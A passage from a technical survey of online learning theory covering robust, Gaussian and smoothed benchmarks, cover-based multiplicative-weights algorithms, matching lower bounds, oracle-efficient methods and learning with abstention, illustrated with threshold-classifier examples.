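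No single radius suits all data, so *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) proposes using the data to set the varying radius described earlier. In one version, each example's radius is proportional to its distance from the nearest example with the opposite label. If the proportion is at most one half, balls around examples with opposite labels never overlap.

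This works well for random samples, but it would defeat the purpose of the perturbed benchmark in online learning. Under this rule, on any sequence that a threshold labels perfectly, the threshold halfway between the highest input labeled 0 and the lowest input labeled 1 would make no robust errors. The benchmark would be 0 even against the bisecting adversary, and the learner's regret would be 5,000 again. Only a radius that stays fixed as the inputs get closer together prevents the adversary from using ever finer distinctions.

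### Is the benchmark too weak?

One objection is that a weaker benchmark makes the test easier. A learner that guesses at random achieves a regret of 40 against the bisecting adversary, and one that fails every candidate achieves zero regret on the exam scores. A researcher could get an impressive regret figure by choosing a large γ.

The objection holds for a regret figure from a single sequence, but the guarantee of Montasser and colleagues covers every sequence, including those where OPT_pert is small. When 0.20 and 0.90 alternate for 10,000 rounds, as in the earlier example, OPT_pert is 0. A learner that guesses has an expected regret of 5,000, while the bound at γ = 0.01 allows 222. The learner isn't told in advance which kind of sequence is coming, so it cannot meet the bound by guessing.

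Nor does the learner have to commit to one radius. Montasser and colleagues point out that it can run a version of the algorithm for each of many radii, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and combine them with multiplicative weights. Its expected number of errors is then at most

min over γ of [OPT_pert(γ) + regret bound(γ)],

plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/γ. Choosing a large γ to flatter the learner no longer works, because the guarantee also holds at every smaller radius.

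Choosing the best radius for each sequence also separates the two sequences that looked alike at γ = 0.01. Passing and failing exam scores are at least 0.0001 apart, so at γ = 0.00004, OPT_pert falls from 5,000 to 0. The regret bound is then about 323, so the guarantee now rules out a learner that fails everyone. On the bisecting adversary's sequence, the sum of OPT_pert and the regret bound stays above 5,000 at every radius, because every learner makes at least 5,000 mistakes in expectation. Bringing OPT_pert down to 0 would take a radius of around 2^−10,000, at which the regret bound alone exceeds 8,000.

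## How can a learner match the perturbed benchmark, and how good can it be?

A learner can match the perturbed benchmark by ignoring differences between inputs that are too small for the benchmark to reward. The bisecting adversary succeeds by choosing inputs ever closer to the boundary, but this does not help against a learner that rounds every input to a fixed grid. Montasser and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm for any class, on any input space that finitely many balls of radius γ can cover.

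### The algorithm

Before the first round, the learner makes three preparations:

1. It chooses a cover Z, a finite set of points such that every possible input lies within γ of at least one of them. The covering number |C| is the size of the smallest such set.
2. It fixes a rule φ that sends each input x to a cover point within γ of x. If several cover points are close enough, any of them will do, but φ must always pick the same one.
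3. It lists every labelling of Z that some predictor in the class H produces. Two predictors that agree on all of Z count once, so the list is finite even if H is infinite. Let N be its length.

The learner then runs multiplicative weights with the N labellings as experts. When xₜ arrives, the learner rounds it to zₜ = φ(xₜ) and uses the experts' labels for zₜ both to predict and to update the weights.

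### Why rounding is harmless against this benchmark

Rounding an input can make an expert wrong even when the threshold it copies is right. Suppose γ = 0.01 and φ rounds the input 0.497, which has label 1, to the cover point 0.49. The threshold 0.495 labels 0.497 correctly but outputs 0 at 0.49, so the expert that copies it is wrong. This mistake would break a guarantee against the clean benchmark, which counts no error for the threshold in this round. The perturbed benchmark does count a robust error, because 0.49 lies in the ball around 0.497.

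The general proof is just as short:

- Take any h in H and any round in which h makes no robust error. Then h gives the label yₜ to every point of B(xₜ,γ).
- The cover point zₜ lies in that ball, so h(zₜ) = yₜ.
- The labelling that h produces on Z is one of the experts, and it is therefore right in this round.

This expert can only be wrong in rounds where h makes a robust error. Applying this to the h with the fewest robust errors gives

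min over labellings g of Σₜ 1[g(zₜ) ≠ yₜ] ≤ OPT_pert.

Multiplicative weights has expected regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) against the best labelling, so

expected mistakes ≤ OPT_pert + √(T ln N / 2).

The argument holds for any sequence. It also doesn't depend on multiplicative weights, because any online learner for the finite list can be compared with OPT_pert in the same way.

### Counting the labellings

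A set of n points has 2ⁿ possible labellings, which would make ln N proportional to n. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d produces far fewer when n is much larger than d. The number is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" for i from 0 to d, which is at most (en/d)^d. With n = |C|, this gives the regret bound that Montasser and colleagues state, where vc is the VC dimension of H:

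expected mistakes − OPT_pert ≤ √(T · vc · ln(e|C|/vc)).

For thresholds on [0,1] at γ = 0.01, the points 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99 form a cover of size 50. A threshold labels the cover points below it 0 and the rest 1. Anywhere from 0 to 50 cover points can lie below it, so there are 51 possible labellings.

If OPT_pert is 0, one of the 51 labellings is right in every round. The learner can then use Halving, which makes at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 mistakes, so at most five. An adversary that keeps OPT_pert at 0 can force five mistakes at this radius, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

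In the agnostic case, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most √(10,000 × ln 51 / 2) ≈ 140. The general formula gives a looser bound of 222 because it uses 50e ≈ 136 instead of the exact count of 51, which alone would raise the bound to 157, and omits the factor of 1/2 under the root.

These are upper limits, and the learner's actual errors can depend on where the cover points fall. In the previous section's exam example, all scores are between 0.49 and 0.51, the pass mark is 0.5, and OPT_pert is 5,000. With the cover above, failing scores round to 0.49 and passing scores to 0.51, provided φ rounds a score of exactly 0.5 up. One labelling is then right about every candidate, and the learner makes at most 140 errors in expectation. If the cover is instead 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, nearly every score rounds to 0.50, so the learner can't distinguish passes from fails and makes about 5,000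 errors, which is still within the guarantee.

### Why the covering number has to appear

The covering number describes the input space rather than the class, and one might hope for a bound that depends on the VC dimension alone. Montasser and colleagues rule this out by constructing, for any space, a class that needs the extra term:

1. Choose m points that are more than 2γ apart, so that the balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. The space has room for at least as many such points as its covering number at radius 2γ.
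2. Put the points in some order and divide them into d groups of about m/d points each.
3. Give each group its own thresholds. A threshold picks one point in the group, outputs 1 on the balls around that point and all later ones, and outputs 0 on the balls around earlier ones. A predictor in the class consists of one threshold for each group, chosen independently.

The VC dimension of this class is d, because predictors can label one point from each group in every possible way but can never label two points in the same group 1 and then 0.

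Each predictor is constant on each ball, so perturbing any of the m points does not change its predictions, and the perturbed benchmark equals the clean one. The adversary can bisect the groups one after another, taking about log₂(m/d) steps per group, which gives a mistake tree of depth d log₂(m/d). Any learner, randomised or not, must then have regret of order √(T d log(m/d)), by the coin-flipping argument of Ben-David and colleagues.

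The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a constant factor, except that one uses the covering number at radius γ and the other at 2γ. In n dimensions, doubling the radius divides the covering number by roughly 2ⁿ, which lowers its logarithm by about 0.7n. That logarithm is about n ln(1/γ), so the difference matters little when γ is small.

The same adversary works against ordinary thresholds. At γ = 0.01 the tree has depth 5, so no learner can guarantee regret below √(5 × 10,000 / 8) ≈ 79 over 10,000 rounds. The algorithm's guarantee of 140 is within a factor of two of the best possible.

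The theorem shows that the covering number matters for some class on every space, but not necessarily for every class. If H contains only the two constant predictors, its VC dimension is 1 and the general formula still gives a bound of 222. But the list has only two labellings, however fine the cover, and using this exact count gives a bound of 59. Halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a plane they fall on, also have a smaller bound than the general formula gives.

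### Learning without a fixed radius

As before, the learner does not have to choose γ in advance. It can run copies of the algorithm for the radii 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and combine them with a second layer of multiplicative weights. With 20 copies, the smallest radius is about a millionth, and the second layer adds at most √(T ln 20 / 2) expected errors, or about 122 over 10,000 rounds. With 40 copies, the smallest radius is about a trillionth, and this bound rises only to about 136. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, and the regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which produces the doubly logarithmic term mentioned earlier. If the starting weights favour larger radii, the list can continue without a smallest radius.

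For a radius that falls between two on the list, the learner loses little by using the next smaller one. The benchmark at that smaller radius is no larger, and because the smaller radius is at least half the original, its cover of an interval is at most about twice the size.

An extra 122 errors is a lot compared with a regret of 140, but it is worth accepting when a wrong radius could cause more than that, as with the exam scores.

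### When the benchmark is small

The √T in the regret bound is pessimistic if the best comparator rarely errs. With a learning rate suited to a small benchmark, multiplicative weights satisfies

expected mistakes ≤ OPT_pert + √(2 · OPT_pert · ln N) + ln N.

For the 51 labellings, this bound limits the regret to about 4 if OPT_pert is 0, 32 if it is 100 and 93 if it is 1,000. These figures do not grow with the number of rounds, whereas the ordinary bound rises from 140 over 10,000 rounds to about 1,400 over a million. Over 10,000 rounds, the ordinary bound is lower once OPT_pert exceeds about 2,360.

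In the robustly realizable case, the limit of 4 mistakes is lower than the 5 that Halving can make because the limit is an average over the learner's random choices, and the adversary must fix each label without knowing those choices.

The right learning rate depends on the benchmark, which the learner does not know in advance. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) handles the same problem for the clean benchmark by resetting the rate in every round according to the fewest errors any surviving expert has made so far. The underlying analysis holds for any finite list of experts, so the method also works for the labellings of a cover, with somewhat larger constants.

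### Partial concepts and the optimal regret

The bound from the cover is nearly tight for some classes and loose for others. Partial concepts, which are predictors that may be undefined on some inputs, give an exact measure of each class's difficulty. For example, at γ = 0.01, the threshold 0.5 becomes a partial concept that outputs 0 below 0.49 and 1 from 0.51 upwards, and is undefined in between.

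*Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) describes an undefined value as one for which both predictions are acceptable. For regret, this is equivalent to the perturbed benchmark, even though that benchmark counts an error against the comparator there whatever the label. Because the comparator always errs in such a round, a mistake by the learner adds nothing to the difference between their error counts.

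The Littlestone dimension extends to partial concepts if a path in a mistake tree counts only when some partial concept is defined at every input along it and agrees with every label. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) explains that this generalised dimension again gives the optimal mistake bound on realizable sequences. For thresholds, the dimension is infinite at γ = 0 and 5 at γ = 0.01.

The Standard Optimal Algorithm, run on the partial concepts, is therefore the best deterministic learner when OPT_pert is 0. The expert construction of Ben-David and colleagues can extend it to the agnostic case if each expert updates the algorithm only in the rounds where the expert flips the algorithm's prediction. One of these experts then predicts correctly in every round where the best partial concept is defined and correct, so the regret is about √(LT ln T / 2), where L is the Littlestone dimension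 of the partial class.

For thresholds at γ = 0.01, this regret bound is about 480, which is worse than the cover's bound of 140. It is better for classes with many labellings but short mistake trees. Suppose each predictor outputs 1 in just one of a trillion separate regions, each large enough to contain a ball of radius γ. The cover then has at least a trillion labellings, so its regret bound over 10,000 rounds is at least 372. But L is 1, because a single positive example identifies the region, so the bound that uses L is about 215.

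The cover implies that L is finite, which does not follow from the definition of the partial class alone. Halving on the list makes at most log₂ N mistakes, so L ≤ vc · log₂(e|C|/vc).

Cheung and colleagues construct a partial class with Littlestone dimension at most 2 that becomes a class of infinite VC dimension however one fills in the undefined values, so no learnable class of fully defined concepts extends it. This cannot happen when there is a finite cover, because the rule that outputs h(φ(x)) at x is defined everywhere, agrees with the partial concept of h wherever that concept is defined, and takes only N different forms as h varies.

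### The cost of computing it

Multiplicative weights has regret that grows with ln N, but its running time grows with N. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) points this out for expert algorithms in general. The 51 weights for thresholds are easy to store, but in higher dimensions the list soon becomes impossible to store.

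The table applies the general formula to linear classifiers on inputs with n coordinates between 0 and 1, where the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.01. The cover is a grid of 50ⁿ points, and the VC dimension is n + 1.

| Coordinates | Cover points | Limit on labellings | Regret bound, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | about 10^10 | 481 |
| 5 | about 3 × 10^8 | about 10^49 | 1,061 |
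| 10 | about 10^17 | about 10^180 | 2,037 |
| 100 | about 10^170 | about 10^17,000 | 19,785 |

With ten coordinates, the guarantee is still informative, but nobody could run the algorithm. With 100, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, and it would only become informative if the game were about four times as long.

Replacing the list with the Standard Optimal Algorithm does not solve the problem. The algorithm must compute the Littlestone dimension in each round, and Attias and colleagues (2026) cite results showing that this dimension is intractable even to approximate for finite classes. For some infinite classes with finite Littlestone dimension, no computable version of the algorithm exists.

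Montasser and colleagues leave efficient algorithms to future work. Researchers who study efficiency usually assume that the learner has an oracle, a procedure that solves an offline problem about the class, and count how often the learner calls it. A weak consistency oracle takes a set of labelled examples and determines whether any predictor in the class fits all of them. An empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle returns a predictor in the class that makes the fewest errors on the set.

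A weak consistency oracle is enough to build the list of labellings. The learner adds the cover points one at a time and, for each labelling so far, asks the oracle whether some predictor can produce each of its two extensions. For the 50-point cover this takes 2,550 calls, all before the first round. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) studies the transductive setting, in which the learner knows the inputs in advance but not their labels. A cover puts the learner in much the same position, since every rounded input comes from a known finite set.

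### What the 2026 oracle results add

The 2026 paper by Attias and colleagues greatly reduces the number of oracle calls needed for agnostic online learning. Earlier methods track every pattern of flips that a base learner might need, and most of these patterns lead to label sequences that no predictor in the class could produce. The new algorithm checks each sequence with a weak consistency oracle as it grows and discards the impossible ones. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, at most about t^vc sequences survive in round t, so the algorithm makes on the order of T^(vc+1) calls in total. In earlier methods, the exponent was exponential in the Littlestone dimension.

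This result bounds regret against OPT and assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, which thresholds on [0,1] lack, so it does not apply directly to the perturbed benchmark. But a learner can round each input xₜ to a point zₜ in the cover and run the algorithm on zₜ. The class is finite on the cover, so its Littlestone dimension is finite too. The inequality proved above then turns a regret bound against the best labelling into one against OPT_pert.

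For linear classifiers with ten coordinates, rounding and pruning together would leave at most about 10^37 label sequences after 10,000 rounds instead of 10^180 labellings. Even 10^37 sequences are far too many to enumerate.

The same paper has a lower bound for the clean benchmark that does not hold for the perturbed one. For some classes of Littlestone dimension 1, a learner that makes Q calls to an ERM oracle, with Q well below √T, must have regret at least of order T/Q against the clean benchmark, so with any fixed number of calls its regret grows in proportion to T. With ten calls, the regret over a million rounds is at least about 45,000. Against the perturbed benchmark, the 2,550 calls for thresholds are enough for regret of order √T in a game of any length.

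*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives a learner that makes only one ERM call per round. The learner adds random Gaussian weights to the past examples and follows whichever predictor then does best. The adversary in this setting draws each input from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of some fixed base distribution. The regret is of order vc·√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

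Rounding also lets this method match the perturbed benchmark. If the base distribution is uniform on the cover C, even an adversary that puts all its probability on one cover point has density |C| with respect to the base, so 1/σ = |C|. Montasser and colleagues use a similar link to smoothed online learning to rederive their regret bound.

However, the regret now grows with √|C| instead of √(ln |C|). Suppose the VC dimension is 20 and the cover has 1,000 points. The list could contain about 10^43 labellings, which is far too many for multiplicative weights, whereas one ERM call per round may well be practical. But even without constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bound of 20√(1,000T) stays above T for the first 400,000 rounds, and the logarithmic factors make that period much longer. With ten coordinates and a cover of 10^17 points, the bound would be useless for any realistic number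 of rounds.

Buzaglo and Hazan avoid this loss. Their method also makes one ERM call per round, and its regret is of order √(T·vc) up to logarithmic factors. However, it assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and that only the labels are adversarial. Under that assumption a learner can already compete with the clean benchmark, so it doesn't need the perturbed one. For adversarial inputs, none of these methods has both regret that grows only with the logarithm of the covering number and a running time that stays manageable as the VC dimension grows.

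## What changes if the perturbations are random rather than worst-case?

The perturbed benchmark counts an error against the comparator if it mislabels even one point in the ball around an input. This is harsh when the perturbations come from measurement noise rather than an opponent, because the noise may almost never land on the mislabeled point. Montasser and colleagues also study a benchmark with random perturbations, which only requires the comparator to be right on a clear majority of noisy copies of each input.

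### Two ways to charge for noise

A noisy copy of x is x + σz, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and σ sets the noise level. The Gaussian benchmark charges a predictor with an error if it mislabels at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the noisy copies:

OPT_gauss = min over h in H of the number of rounds with P[h(xₜ + σz) ≠ yₜ] ≥ 1/2 − ε/2

The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, determines how clear the majority must be. A simpler alternative is the averaged benchmark, which charges the share of copies that the predictor gets wrong:

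OPT_avg = min over h in H of Σₜ P[h(xₜ + σz) ≠ yₜ]

The four points from earlier are 0.20 and 0.47 with label 0, and 0.52 and 0.90 with label 1. With σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the threshold 0.5 mislabels about 27% of the perturbed copies of 0.47 and 34% of those of 0.52. Both shares are below the 40% limit, so the Gaussian benchmark counts no mistakes for this threshold.

| Threshold | Clean errors | Robust errors, γ = 0.05 | Gaussian charge | Averaged charge |
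|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

The threshold 0.4 is better against a worst-case adversary, but 0.5 is better under both kinds of random scoring.

The two random benchmarks can differ greatly. If a predictor gets 40% of the copies wrong in every round, its total loss is 0.4T under the averaged benchmark but 0 under the Gaussian benchmark for any ε below 0.2. For example, let σ = 0.1 and suppose a fair coin picks either 0.475 with label 0 or 0.525 with label 1 in each of 10,000 rounds. The threshold 0.5 mislabels 40.1% of the copies in every round, and no other threshold does noticeably better. OPT_avg is therefore about 4,013, but OPT_gauss at ε = 0.19 is 0.

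The gap is limited in the other direction, when OPT_gauss exceeds OPT_avg. In every round that counts as an error in OPT_gauss, the predictor mislabels at least a 1/2 − ε/2 fraction of the perturbed copies, which adds nearly half an error to OPT_avg. Montasser and colleagues use this to show that OPT_gauss ≤ 2·OPT_avg + εT.

For thresholds, the Gaussian benchmark is the perturbed benchmark with a different radius. It charges a threshold when the input is on the wrong side or within σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/2) of the boundary, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, this radius is about 0.013. A similar equivalence holds for halfspaces, but for general classes neither benchmark is always the stricter one. Take the input 0.5 with label 1 and a radius of 0.04:

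- A predictor that is wrong only between 0.530 and 0.531 has a robust error, but noise almost never lands there.
- A predictor that outputs 1 only between 0.45 and 0.55 has no robust error, but at σ = 0.5 it mislabels about 92% of the noisy copies.

### Competing with the Gaussian benchmark

The cover argument from the previous section also works here, because noise blurs the comparator's decision boundary. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs fall in almost the same places. Moving an input by δ therefore changes the share of copies that a predictor mislabels by at most √(2/π)·δ/σ, or about 0.8δ/σ, however jagged the boundary is. The algorithm of Montasser and colleagues uses this fact as follows:

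1. Build a cover of the input space with radius √(π/32)·σε, about 0.31σε. Rounding an input to its cover point then changes the share of mislabelled copies by at most ε/4.
2. For each cover point, fix M noise vectors, with M of order vc/ε². Choose them so that, for every h in H, the share of these M copies that h mislabels is within ε/4 of the true share. A random draw of this size has a good chance of working, by the argument that makes VC classes learnable from samples.
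3. List every labelling of all these copies that some predictor in H produces.
4. Run multiplicative weights with the labellings as experts. Each expert predicts the majority of its labels on the M copies of the rounded input.

Suppose h mislabels less than a 1/2 − ε/2 fraction of the noisy copies of xₜ. Rounding xₜ to the cover point adds at most ε/4 to this fraction, and sampling M fixed copies adds at most another ε/4, so h mislabels fewer than half of the M copies. The corresponding expert's majority vote is then correct, so this expert errs only in rounds that the benchmark counts as mistakes by h.

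By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the list has at most (c·e|C|/ε²)^vc labellings, where |C| is the size of the cover and c is a constant. This gives the regret bound

expected mistakes − OPT_gauss ≤ √(T · vc · ln(c·e|C|/ε²)).

For inputs in the unit ball in n dimensions, the bound is of order √(T · vc · n · log(1/(σε))).

Montasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. On [0,1], for every ε below 1/2, there are classes for which every learner has regret of order at least √(T · vc · log(|C|/vc)) on some sequence, where |C| is now the covering number at radius 4σε. Their construction again joins groups of thresholds, spaced widely enough that the adversary can bisect each group while the correct threshold incurs no loss in the benchmark.

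Both bounds grow without limit as σ or ε goes to 0. At σ = 0 there is no noise, so the benchmark is OPT. At ε = 0 the noise can still be large, but a threshold mislabels at least half of an input's noisy copies only if the input is on the wrong side of the boundary or exactly on it. The benchmark therefore counts essentially only clean errors, whatever σ is, and the bisecting adversary again forces an expected regret of T/2.

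Blurring h with random noise can also give a guarantee, or certificate, against worst-case perturbations. If h mislabels less than a 1/2 − ε/2 fraction of the noisy copies of x, the majority vote of h over noisy copies is correct at every input within about 0.63σε of x. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes this technique, called randomized smoothing, as a way to turn behaviour under Gaussian noise into such certificates. The certificate covers the majority vote but not h, which may still err at individual points near x.

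### Faster learning from random samples

The averaged benchmark has a counterpart for random samples, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues call smoothed agnostic learning. The learner receives examples from a distribution and must find a predictor whose clean error rate is at most opt_σ + τ, where τ is the permitted excess and

opt_σ = min over f of P[f(x + σz) ≠ y].

The weaker comparator serves only to reduce computation. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* notes that even beating random guessing by a small margin against the ordinary comparator is NP-hard for halfspaces in the worst case.

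The standard method fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels and predicts by checking whether its value exceeds a cutoff. This works if a low-degree polynomial can approximate the best classifier on the data. A threshold jumps from 0 to 1, and for some distributions no such polynomial approximates the jump well. Averaging over noise turns the threshold into the smooth curve Φ((x − θ)/σ), which is much easier to approximate.

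The main results of Chandrasekaran and colleagues cover predictors that depend on only k unknown directions of an n-dimensional input. The Gaussian surface area of the decision boundary, which gives less weight to parts far from the origin, must be at most Γ. If the inputs have tails as light as a Gaussian's, n^poly(kΓ/(στ)) samples are enough, up to a factor for the probability of failure. If all inputs lie in the unit ball, k^poly(Γ/(στ)) samples are enough, a number that does not depend on n. The running time is polynomial in n and the number of samples. Both results restrict large inputs because noise of a fixed size σ would have almost no effect on them.

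These algorithms can also compete with a worst-case comparator. Only noise in the k relevant directions matters, and its length is about σ√k. If σ is of order γ/√(k log(1/τ)), the noise leaves the ball of radius γ with probability at most τ, so opt_σ exceeds the lowest robust error rate in the class by at most τ. For intersections of k halfspaces, a sharper version of this argument gives k^poly(log k/(γτ)) samples, whereas the best earlier running time was exponential in k.

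In December 2025, Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, removed the surface-area condition. For the class of all predictors that depend on k directions, and with δ as the permitted probability of failure, their algorithm needs the following number of samples, up to a constant factor:

- τ⁻² · n^poly(kσ⁻² log(1/τ)) · log(1/δ), if the tails of the inputs shrink faster than exponentially.
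- τ⁻² · n^exp(Õ(k log(1/τ)/σ)) · log(1/δ), if the tails shrink only exponentially. The notation Õ hides logarithmic factors.

In the first case, the exponent depends on τ only through log(1/τ), whereas the exponent in the earlier result contained a power of 1/τ. The result for the second case solves the main open problem that Chandrasekaran and colleagues posed.

These exponents are large even for a single halfspace, and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* gives evidence that this is unavoidable. Its main theorem concerns algorithms that never see individual examples. They ask for the average of a bounded function over the distribution and receive an answer within a chosen tolerance, a model that covers many standard methods. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, such an algorithm must either make 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries or make a query with a tolerance smaller than

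n^−Ω(log(1/τ) + 1/(σ+τ)²).

The Ω hides a constant factor. The best known algorithm has complexity n^(Õ(1/σ²)·log(1/τ)), so the lower bound adds two terms that the upper bound multiplies. At σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the exponent is between about 87 and 460. Without noise it would be 1/τ² = 10,000. The relaxed comparator makes the problem far easier, but the complexity still rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

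### Noise in the data

In all of these results, the noise affects only the comparator's score. In other work, nature adds noise to the data before anyone sees them, so the learner and the comparator predict on the same noisy inputs.

| | Noise in the benchmark | Noise in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Online inputs | Any sequence | Random draws that are not too concentrated |
| Comparator's score | Errors on noisy copies | Errors on the inputs that the learner sees |
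| Weakness of the guarantee | It may allow many errors | It may not apply |

Smoothed online learning is the online version of the second approach. In *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) let the adversary choose a distribution in each round instead of an input. The input is then drawn from that distribution, whose density may be at most 1/s times the uniform density, where s is the parameter the previous section called σ. At s = 1 the inputs are independent uniform draws, and as s approaches 0 the adversary regains full control over them.

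This restriction prevents the bisecting adversary from placing inputs as precisely as it needs to. Each input lands in a given interval of width w with probability at most w/s. Suppose s = 0.01 and the learner has narrowed the threshold to an interval of width 0.00001. On average, at most one input in a thousand will then land in that interval, and the learner can infer the labels of the others.

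The regret against the ordinary clean benchmark is of order √(T · vc · log(T/s)). The proof replaces H with a finite list that contains, for every predictor in H, a stand-in that disagrees with it with probability at most s/T under the uniform distribution. Under any permitted distribution, the two disagree with probability at most 1/T, so the stand-in makes at most one extra error on average over the whole game. A list of (41T/s)^vc predictors is enough, and running multiplicative weights on it gives the bound.

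The best predictor in hindsight depends on where the inputs fell, so the stand-ins have to work for all predictors at once. If the adversary fixes its distributions in advance, the inputs are independent and standard VC arguments are enough. But an adversary that reacts to earlier inputs can make later ones depend on them. Haghtalab and her co-authors handled this case for halfspaces and several other common classes. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) extended the result to every class of finite VC dimension and proved that regret of order √(T · vc · log(1/(s·vc))) is unavoidable for some classes.

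If the assumption holds, it can give a much stronger guarantee than relaxing the benchmark does. In the earlier exam example, where all scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the perturbed benchmark is 5,000 errors. Suppose each score is drawn at random from the 201 possible values in that range. Relative to a uniform distribution over all 10,001 four-decimal scores between 0 and 1, s is about 0.02. Leaving out constants, the bound is then about 360 errors above the clean benchmark, which is 0.

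*Learning with Simulators* assumes that an approximate simulator of the process exists. This assumption restricts the sequence as a whole rather than each round, so inputs can depend strongly on each other, but the paper's results generally do not allow adversarial labels.

### Adding the noise oneself

A learner can also create the smoothness itself by adding Gaussian noise to every input and running a smoothed online algorithm on the noisy copies, as Montasser and colleagues describe. Even if the adversary picks a single point, the density of its noisy copy is at most (1/(σ√(2π)))ⁿ, so 1/s is at most the volume of the input space, enlarged to make room for the noise, divided by (σ√(2π))ⁿ. The algorithm has low regret against the best predictor on the noisy copies, and therefore also against the averaged benchmark. This approach needs no assumption about the adversary, but the benchmark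 is again relaxed.

In the coin-flip example with the inputs 0.475 and 0.525, a learner that sees only noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must err in at least 40.1% of the rounds on average, or about 4,013 times. A learner that instead rounds each input to a cover of radius 0.024, and uses a learning rate suited to a small benchmark, makes only about three mistakes in expectation, because the threshold 0.5 has no robust errors at that radius.

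### Which input distributions allow learning?

Bounded density is sufficient for regret that depends on the VC dimension, but it is not necessary. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, found the exact condition. They call a family of distributions generalized smooth if there are a base distribution μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(q) → 0 as q → 0, such that

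μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)) for every μ in the family and every region A.

Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(q) = q/s. For an adversary that must choose its distributions from the family, they proved that three statements are equivalent:

- The family is generalized smooth.
- For every class of finite VC dimension, some learner's regret per round goes to 0, at a rate that holds for every such adversary.
- For every class of thresholds, under any ranking of the inputs, some learner's average number of mistakes per round eventually goes to 0 on realizable sequences.

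The third statement is enough, although it looks much weaker than the second because it covers only very simple classes and specifies no rate. The proof uses the bisecting adversary again. If a family is not generalized smooth, the adversary has infinitely many disjoint regions to choose from and can hit each with at least some fixed probability q. The proof orders these regions like the rational numbers, so that another region always lies between any two. The adversary can then bisect among regions instead of points, forcing a number of mistakes proportional to qT.

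If the learner knows the family, its regret depends on the fragmentation number N(q), the largest number of disjoint regions that can each receive probability at least q under some permitted distribution. The upper bound is of order √(T · vc · ln(T·N(q))) + qT, with q chosen to minimize it. Under ordinary smoothness with s = 0.01, a region that receives probability 0.1 must have probability at least 0.001 under the base distribution, so N(0.1) is at most 1,000. An unrestricted adversary on [0,1] can put all its probability on any single point, so N(q) is infinite for every q and the bound gives no guarantee.

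Learning is still possible without knowledge of the base distribution, but the regret then depends on a power of 1/s instead of a logarithm. The method of Voitovych and colleagues from the previous section works without knowledge of the base distribution, s or T. Earlier efficient methods either had to draw samples from the base distribution or assumed that some predictor in the class fits the labels. The new method's regret is within a factor of √vc of the best possible when the base distribution is unknown.

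When s is small, the rate is much worse if the base distribution is unknown. The table compares the rates for known and unknown base distributions, with VC dimension 1 and 10,000 rounds. It omits constants and, for the unknown base, logarithmic factors.

| s | Known base, √(T ln(T/s)) | Unknown base, √(T/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 372 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 429 | 10,000 |

At s = 0.0001, the second bound equals the number of rounds and guarantees nothing.

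### Letting the learner abstain

A third way around the impossibility result is to let the learner abstain from predicting. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of independent draws from one distribution, into which an adversary may insert any number of inputs of its choice. Some predictor in the class labels every input correctly. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on inputs the adversary did not insert, and the learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. A learner that knows the distribution can keep its mistakes to order vc·log T, with at most two counted abstentions in expectation. For thresholds over 10,000 rounds, the explicit bound is 32 mistakes, even if the adversary bisects. If the distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes its insertions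 in advance, the learner can choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1 and make order T^α mistakes and, in expectation, order vc·T^(1−α) counted abstentions. With α = 1/2, a learner of thresholds makes order 100 mistakes over 10,000 rounds and, in expectation, order 100 counted abstentions. For some classes, no learner can improve the order of both numbers at once.

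## Which linear learners look good under which benchmark?

Relaxed benchmarks for linear classifiers are much older than OPT_pert. They use the margin, which is how far an input lies on the correct side of the decision boundary.

A linear classifier, or halfspace, has a weight vector w with one number for each of the d coordinates of the input. It computes the score ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts its sign, so it is convenient to write the labels as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The boundary is the set of inputs with score 0, a flat surface through the origin at right angles to w. The normalised margin of an example (x, y) is

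m = y⟨w,x⟩ / ‖w‖,

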